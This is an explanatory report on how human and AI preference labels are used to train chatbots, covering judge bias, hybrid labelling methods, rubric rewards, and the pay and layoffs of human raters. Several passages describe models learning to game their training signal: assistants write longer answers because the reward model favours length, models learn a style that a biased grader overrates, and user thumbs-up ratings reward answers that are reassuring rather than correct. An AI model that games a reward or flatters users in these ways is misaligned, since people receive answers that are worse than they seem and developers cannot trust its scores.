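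Developers more often collect one label for each of many pairs, but the result is similar. The reward model learns from the judge's errors to score longer answers higher, and the assistant then learns to write longer answers, even to prompts where the judge's preference for length had made no difference.

Human labels can be biased too. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA had its annotators check whether code contained enough explanatory comments. If most users would prefer code with fewer comments, every annotator who followed that instruction would err in the same direction, and hiring more annotators would not correct the error. The "low bias" in Lambert's rule is therefore relative, and it also depends on whose preferences the labels should represent, since trained annotators may choose differently from ordinary users.

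### AI judgments and what readers vote for

In *Too Good to Be Real*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in AI judgments by comparing them with votes on Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions. Because answers to popular questions get more votes, the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels.

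Four LLM judges reproduced this ranking poorly. Their average scores ranged from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A simple predictor that used ratings of each answer's logic, emotional appeal and style scored 0.36.

Zhang and colleagues also had language models write answers intended for each of the four levels. A predictor trained on these answers identified the intended level of other AI answers almost perfectly, scoring 0.95, but it scored −0.07 on answers from the websites. When the models aimed for more votes, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the websites, answers with emotional appeal and memorable wording tended to get more votes, while those with explicit logic tended to get slightly fewer.

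This fits the idea of a shared AI bias, but votes are a weak substitute for preference labels. Readers may upvote a joke that does not answer the question, and early answers have longer to collect votes. When 100 people compared AI answers with matching real ones, they preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of pairs, even though they found it less human in 93.3%. So people who compare answers side by side, as hired annotators do, may value some of the same qualities as AI judges. Zhang and colleagues tested the LLM judges only against other automatic methods, so it is unclear whether annotators would have predicted the votes any better.

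### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

If AI judges are reliable on easy pairs, a developer can save human effort for the hard ones. According to Lambert, early research suggested that AI labels could completely replace human ones, especially on chat tests. Later work used a wider range of tests, including some for reasoning, and favoured sending a set of hard pairs to people and most of the rest to a model.

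The difficulty is knowing which pairs are challenging before anyone has checked them. Xu and colleagues use a reward model to find them:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, then scores the same pairs. The software subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's.
3. If the difference is large and positive, the label fits the general pattern and the software trusts it. If the difference is strongly negative, the label contradicts the pattern and the software can reverse it. People label pairs from the doubtful region between these extremes.
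4. A new reward model trains on the trusted AI labels and the human ones, with each human label repeated four times so that the far more numerous AI labels do not drown it out. The process then starts again from step 2.

For example, a pair with a difference of 3 would keep its label, a pair at −3 would have its label reversed, and a pair at −0.2 might go to a person. The exact cutoffs depend on where the scores start to change sharply.

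Xu and colleagues ran this process on a random quarter of each dataset, then had the final reward model label the rest. Human labels covered 6% of the dialogue pairs (about 9,700 of 161,000) and 7% of the summary pairs (about 6,500 of 93,000). Agreement with the reference labels on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries.

The choice of which pairs people labelled mattered. An assistant trained on the resulting dialogue labels beat the SFT model 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% when people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs. In a separate test of the reward model, five rounds without human labels raised its accuracy from 75.0% to 75.7%, while five rounds with them raised it to 87.7%. The reward model could find doubtful labels but needed outside information to correct them.

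The 6% is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody labelled anything new for the experiment. Whenever the method called for a human label, Xu and colleagues took it from the cleaned labels, from which the reward model had already removed many apparent human errors. Those cleaned labels had required human judgments on the entire dataset. A developer without existing labels would have to rely on real annotators, who would make mistakes, probably more on the hard pairs this method selects.

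### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Xia and colleagues estimate how far AI labels distort the training as a whole and subtract that distortion, rather than finding individual wrong labels.

A simple version estimates how often people prefer the longer of two answers. An AI judge labels 100,000 pairs and chooses the longer answer in 70% of them. People and the judge both label another 1,000 pairs, where the judge chooses the longer answer 72% of the time and people 60%. The judge's bias is therefore about 12 points, and the corrected estimate for the large set is 70 − 12 = 58%. The human figure of 60% would have been slightly too high because the 1,000 pairs happened to include more good long answers than usual, as shown by the judge choosing the longer answer in 72% of them, compared with 70% of the large set.

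Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to DPO's loss, the number that training tries to reduce and that measures how badly the model fits the labels:

Corrected loss = loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss on the human-labelled pairs using AI labels − loss on the same pairs using human labels)

If the judge always agreed with people, the term in brackets would be zero. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, each pair also gets a weight so that the human-labelled sample resembles the AI-labelled one. Under the proof's assumptions, the number of human labels needed to correct the judge's errors and reach a given accuracy is proportional to how often the judge disagrees with people.

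To test the method, Xia and colleagues started with public human labels and reversed 40% of them at random to stand in for AI labels. They then restored the true label for a fifth of the pairs. GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with reference answers:

| Labels used for training | Summary win rate | Dialogue win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All true labels | 80% | 68% |
| Mixed labels, without correction | 65% | 55% |
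| Mixed labels, with correction | 79% | 67% |

The correction recovered nearly all of the loss. Just adding the true labels to the mixture did not, because about a third of the labels were still wrong. However, randomly reversed labels are noisy but not biased in the sense of Lambert's rule, because they do not favour longer answers or any other kind. The experiment therefore did not test the problem the method is meant to solve.

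Another experiment comes closer, with a small Qwen3 model supplying the AI labels and a larger one standing in for the human labeler. The two agreed on only 62% of pairs, and the small model's errors were probably more systematic than random reversals. A correction using a few of the larger model's labels raised the dialogue win rate from 72% to 79%, compared with 84% when the larger model supplied every label. But the larger model also graded the results, so the experiment shows that a few of its labels can train an assistant to give responses it grades more highly. Whether a few human labels would likewise improve responses as judged by people remains to be tested.

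### Why developers and researchers reach different conclusions

Lambert reports a view among developers that human data is a competitive advantage. These academic results seem to conflict with that view, but both could be right. The experiments mostly trained models with a few billion parameters or fewer on short dialogues and Reddit summaries. A company that sells an assistant to millions of people may care about small differences in tone or judgment that such tests would miss.

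One hypothesis is that human labels give developers finer control over a model's personality or its behavior in a real product. Lambert writes that nobody has studied this, and that no study has focused on the balance of human and AI labels across a broad range of subjects. The industry view is hard to check. Companies may have private experiments that support it, or they may keep buying human data because their rivals do.

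A model grader that shares the biases of the judge that labelled the training data will overrate the trained model. This problem also makes DeepSeek-R1's Arena Hard score hard to interpret. Suppose people like two assistants equally, so each should win 50% of comparisons. If one has learned a style that the grader scores too highly, and this turns a tenth of its losses into wins, its win rate rises to 55%. Several of the differences reported above are smaller than this five-point gain.

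Xu and colleagues partly guarded against this by using a Claude model to grade the models trained on GPT-4o's labels. But using a grader from another company removes only a grader's bias towards its own family of models. The agreement rates in *TaP* suggest that models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

Human evaluation avoids the shared AI bias, though people can also be swayed by length. Both models trained by Lee and colleagues wrote longer answers than the SFT model, but they still beat it after the researchers adjusted for length. In the August 2026 study of probe labels, people and an LLM judge favoured the same side in all six comparisons, which is some evidence that model grading can be trusted. But some of those comparisons were against a model trained on random labels, which is an easy test. According to *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based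 Label Propagation*, having people repeat all the automatic comparisons would have taken about 20,000 human judgments, the kind of work the method was designed to avoid.

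## What work is left for human raters?

People still choose between pairs of answers, but much of the work that journalists and job listings described in 2025 and 2026 is different. Workers write ideal answers and grading criteria, look for questions that a model gets wrong, and check a model's work in their own profession. Most of this work isn't counted as preference labels, though one list of criteria can determine hundreds of them. The evidence fits a shift towards more expensive human judgments better than a general phasing-out of people, but companies have let specialists go as well as generalists.

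### From choosing answers to writing criteria

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, which The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026. One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had moved into content marketing before AI automated much of it. She joined a Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. A single task took hours.

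Other projects divide this work among different people:

| Task | What the worker produces | Is it a preference label? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | A choice | Yes |
| Grading an answer against a rubric | One or more scores | Only if the developer pairs it with another graded answer |
| Writing a rubric | Criteria for a good answer to one prompt | No |
| Reviewing a rubric | A score for another worker's criteria | No |
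| Writing a "golden output" | An ideal answer, sometimes with the reasoning behind it | No |
| Writing a "stumper" | A request that the model fails | No |
| "World-building" | The files and messages of an invented business | No |

Dzieza attributes the change to the limits of the older ratings. Chatbots trained on them became good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception because running code shows whether it works. Nobody can test a financial analysis or an advertisement that way, so AI companies paid professionals to write criteria that could serve as a test.

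Stumpers are useful because a model learns little from requests it already handles well. If all its answers to a prompt earn full marks, reinforcement learning has no better answer to favour. Stumpers are hard to find because models fail in odd places. According to Dzieza, a model that solves advanced physics problems may tell a traveller to change trains between two lines that never meet.

World-building, which means creating the records of an invented company, takes the most labour. Mercor gives a team its own email accounts, calendars and chat app, and the team acts as the company's staff. It produces a hundred or more files about one decision, such as whether a mining company should start building data centres. One worker remembered doing this for 16 hours a day, several days in a row. A second team then uses the files to write tasks that a model working inside the invented company fails,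 along with rubrics and ideal answers.

Some raters also still do the older kind of work. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a September 2025 Guardian passage about a worker at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. She saw a prompt and two answers, chose the one that better followed the guidelines, and rated it for violations. Her job resembled that of InstructGPT's contractors, except that she was also occasionally asked to stump the model.

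People also judge taste and language. Mercor's job listing *Rubrics Writer / Auditor* describes creative professionals grading a model's design and prose on craft, such as "whether the prose earns its length", and flagging technically competent work that a client would never accept. For her second project, Katya graded real conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English. She judged whether the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

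The number of people who evaluate finished models is harder to establish. Lambert writes that LLM judges now do much of the scoring in evaluations, while people still have to create the benchmarks and establish the right answers. Workers often can't tell whether their ratings will be used to train a model or test one. Mercor's managers refer to the customer only as "the client", and nobody told Katya what her first project was for.

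### How one rubric produces many labels

Lambert gives an example of a rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. It has ten criteria. Five are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts and taking each from a different culture and period. The other five are softer principles about matters such as clear organisation and engaging language. Training with a rubric of this kind usually works as follows:

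1. An expert writes the criteria and marks how much each one matters.
2. The assistant writes several answers to the prompt.
3. An LLM judge scores every answer on every criterion.
4. Software combines the scores into a single reward for each answer.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely, and the assistant writes new ones.

A common way to do step 4 is a weighted average:

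Reward = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

Here vₖ is the answer's score on criterion k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. Suppose the curator's rubric had only three criteria: naming five artifacts (weight 5), choosing them from different cultures (3) and lively prose (2). A dull answer that meets the first two and scores 0.2 for prose gets (5 + 3 + 0.4) / 10 = 0.84. A lively answer that names five artifacts, two of them Egyptian, gets (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.70. If the expert had given lively prose a weight of 5 and different cultures a weight of 2, the dull answer would get (5 + 2 + 1) / 12 = 0.67 and the lively one (5 + 0 + 5) / 12 = 0.83.

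The expert's choice of weights decided which answer won, though the expert never saw either one. With 16 answers to the prompt, the rewards imply an order for 120 pairs. If training uses the prompt five times, with new answers each time, one rubric orders 600 pairs. A developer that counts human preference labels would record none for these pairs. A mistake in the rubric would also be hard to correct afterwards, because the judge would have repeated it in every score.

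The number of human labels can be misleading because it can fall while spending on people stays the same. Mercor claims to pay an average of $86 an hour. At that rate, a worker who spends three hours on a rubric earns $258, enough to pay for about 258 comparisons at the low end of Lambert's price range. A developer that moves this money from comparisons to rubrics therefore loses about 258 human labels from its total.

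Developers don't always need an expert for step 1. Lambert reproduces instructions that researchers give a language model to make it write rubrics for science questions. The model is given a question and an ideal answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria. Useful content gets a weight from 1 to 5, and common mistakes get −1 or −2. A person may still have written the ideal answer. Some developers also start from one general rubric for a whole subject, so a few pages of criteria could guide scoring for thousands of prompts.

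### Sixteen people and a model that writes rubrics

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, returned to ordinary human comparisons but used them to train a model to write rubrics for judging long research reports, which have no answer key. Having experts write a rubric for every question would cost too much, and choosing the better of two reports is easier.

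The team hired 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, to compare pairs of reports. Models had written the questions and the reports, and a filter had removed the weaker reports to make the choices difficult. Three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and the majority choice became the label. This took 16,953 choices, or about 1,060 per person.

A language model then learned to write rubrics. It wrote several for each question, and an LLM judge used each one to score both reports. A rubric earned +1 if the report the experts preferred scored higher and −1 otherwise. The model also earned points when an LLM judge rated the rubric coherent and complete, and lost a point for breaking the required format.

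On pairs kept back for testing, the rubrics picked the experts' choice this often:

| Source of the rubric | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| General criteria written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5, given instructions only | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, trained on an LLM judge's opinion of its rubrics | 61.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, trained on the experts' choices | 64.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, trained on both | 65.7% |

People wrote the general criteria, but these did no better than guessing, apparently because criteria that suit every research report are not specific enough to judge any particular one. The experts' choices seem to have added about four points to the result from the LLM judge's opinion alone. However, the test had only about 565 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about four points.

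Lv and colleagues describe the result as close to the most that any model could achieve, because two experts agreed with each other only 71.4% of the time. Whether that is right depends on why the experts disagreed. If the disputed pairs had no right answer, no judge could predict the majority much more than 72% of the time. If instead every pair had a right answer and experts made independent mistakes, each expert would be right about 83% of the time and the majority of three about 92%. A perfect judge would then match 92% of the labels, and the rubric writer could still improve considerably. The actual limit is probably somewhere between the two, since experts agreed more often on law than on the arts.

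The rubrics also worked as a training signal. An AI research assistant trained with them scored 49.3 on a report-writing benchmark, while the same assistant trained with rubrics from GPT-5 scored 43.4. LLM judges graded the reports, so human readers may see a smaller gain.

The approach appeals to developers because the experts work only once. Lv and colleagues say they want to turn "a recurring annotation burden into a reusable source of supervision". The assistant's reinforcement learning used no new human labels, so its human share by count would be zero, but its rewards still depended on what 16 people liked. The choice of those 16 therefore matters more than the choice of any 16 among Llama 2's annotators.

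### Who is hired, and what the work pays

Advertised hourly rates vary widely. Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings that paid from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. In July, InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) reported an offer of $90 to $150 for financial advisers to audit how a model builds portfolios and plans retirement withdrawals. Creative work on Mercor has paid $60 to $80. By October, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

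These are advertisements, and a high rate for one specialist is weak evidence of typical pay. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed had seen requirements grow during a project while time limits and pay shrank. Katya's third project was much like her first, but she also had to stump the model, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Another worker's time limit for a task fell from eight hours to three and a half.

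Poorly paid annotation work also continues. The news agency AFP reported on it in October 2025, in an article Dawn published as *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025).

People who take the better-paid work often have few alternatives. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who need extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. OpenAI has also reportedly sought out specific groups. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) cites reports from The Information that the company was working with Juilliard music students and from Bloomberg that it was using former investment bankers.

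#### How many people is 30,000?

Vendors' headcounts call for caution because vendors sell access to the people they count. Mercor's best-known figure, 30,000, has appeared with two meanings. In Fortune it is the number of contractors the company hired in 2025, while in Dzieza's account it is roughly the number of professionals who work on the platform each week.

Mercor's other claims suggest that most of its 30,000 people work few hours. Fortune reports that Mercor pays out about $2 million a day. At $86 an hour, that pays for about 23,000 hours of work a day, or 163,000 a week. This averages about five and a half hours a week per person, and the total equals only about 4,100 full-time jobs. The estimate would change if the $86 is an average across job listings instead of hours worked.

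Scale AI makes a larger but vaguer claim, that it has more than 700,000 people with degrees. That figure may include people who are registered with the company but have no work. The same person can also be registered with several companies, so adding up the vendors' figures could count some people more than once. In an account excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter describes being hired for and dropped from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

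Even recorded hours can understate how long raters work. Chris, a television writer whom Dzieza interviewed, feared losing his place for working too slowly, so he switched off the monitoring software while he read instructions, and sometimes finished tasks unpaid.

The sums are still large compared with what preference labels used to cost. At $1 each, all of Llama 2's human comparisons would cost less than Mercor claims to pay in a day. Its daily payments have apparently risen, from over $1.5 million in November 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, to $2 million two months later, according to Fortune. Some of that growth may be business that Mercor took from other vendors.

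### The cuts at xAI and GlobalLogic

In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 of the 1,500 people who annotated data for its chatbot, Grok. Business Insider first reported the layoffs, and Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* summarises its story. The cuts fell on generalists, while xAI kept recruiting specialists in fields such as medicine and finance. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) describes the cuts as a prelude to a tenfold increase in specialist tutors.

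For a while xAI seemed to follow that plan. In March 2026 it was advertising for bankers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). In June it paused hiring of specialists as well, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Perhaps xAI needed fewer experts than it had expected. But it had employed its tutors directly, while its rivals mostly use outside contractors, so it may instead have planned to contract the work out.

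The cuts to Google's raters are even harder to explain as a switch from generalists to experts. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reported that more than 200 contractors at GlobalLogic and other firms lost their work in August 2025. They had evaluated, edited and rewritten Gemini's answers. Sharma's *Google Cuts Over 200 AI Contractors Amid Project Ramp-Down* (2025) describes them as "super raters", many with advanced degrees.

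WIRED also saw internal documents about automating the rating. Particle's *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, a summary of the WIRED article, says the plan was to use data the human raters had produced. This is the most direct evidence that a contractor meant to replace raters with a model trained on their judgments, but it does not show that automation caused these layoffs. At least two former workers complained to the US labour board that they had lost their jobs for organising and speaking up about conditions. The cuts were also small compared with the thousands of contractors who did this work for Google.

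### Judgments from users

Some human preferences cost a developer almost nothing because users supply them. These include the thumbs-up ratings that Anthropic may train on, the choices between two answers that OpenAI sometimes asks ChatGPT users to make, and the LMArena votes used for one of NVIDIA's judges.

A thumbs-up rates only one answer, but a developer can train a reward model on it by changing the usual formula to P(thumbs-up) = σ(r(A)). Answers likely to please users then get higher scores, which the developer could use to rank any two answers.

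Users could supply many ratings. If an assistant gives 100 million answers a day and users rate one in a thousand, the developer would get 100,000 ratings a day. In two weeks, it would have about as many as Meta collected from its annotators for Llama 2.

Users know what they wanted, whereas a hired rater reading someone else's question about a difficult email has to guess. But nobody trains users to follow guidelines, and those who rate responses may be unusually pleased or annoyed. A user who asks a medical question often can't tell whether the answer is right, and may reward one that is merely reassuring. If most users erred in the same direction, their errors would not cancel out over millions of ratings.

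User ratings substitute most directly for the work of generalist raters, who judge whether an everyday answer is pleasant and useful. They are a much weaker substitute for the work of a lawyer who finds the flaw in a contract. Developers don't disclose how many user ratings they train on, so it is unclear how much paid work they have replaced.

### Phased out, or fewer and costlier judgments?

One common account of these changes is that human raters are being phased out, and each rubric or comparison they produce helps train the model that will replace them. Another is that developers are replacing many cheap judgments with fewer expensive ones.

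The evidence is mixed on whether companies are phasing out human raters generally. If they were, spending on raters should be falling, even for specialists. xAI's pause, the loss of the super raters and the effort to have models write rubrics suggest a decline. But Mercor's claimed payments rose, and NVIDIA bought more human labels after 2024 even as models supplied a growing share of its data.

 

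The second account explains more, especially the current spending on rubrics, stumpers and invented companies, and its mechanism is plausible. As Meta found with Llama 2, better models produce more near-ties, so an ordinary comparison gives a reward model less information even if its price stays the same. A hard prompt or an expert's criteria can separate answers that a generalist would call equally good. Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor sells the services of people who write rubrics, makes a similar case as a guest on the podcast Conversations with Tyler. According to the summary of the episode, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, AI companies need rubrics more than raw text.

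The claim that humans now make fewer judgments is weak, because nobody has published the total number. Felicis, a venture capital firm that has invested in Mercor, has an interest in presenting expert work as the future, yet it says high-volume rating is still "a big part of the data market", though with diminishing returns. Expert work may not have replaced most of the cheap comparisons.

Costly judgments may not stay human for long either. Lambert expects people to remain essential where models are not yet reliable, but models are becoming reliable at more tasks. A banker who writes good rubrics for a common kind of financial analysis helps make further rubrics of that kind unnecessary. Developers could keep spending heavily on people while needing each specialism only briefly, so vendors would see steady demand even as workers were repeatedly laid off. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig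 Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) calls AI training the one clear example of new work that AI has created, but its title raises the same doubt.

A company can keep spending on human judgment while individual raters lose their work. A generalist whom xAI dismissed in 2025 could not take one of its new jobs in medicine or finance without training in that field.
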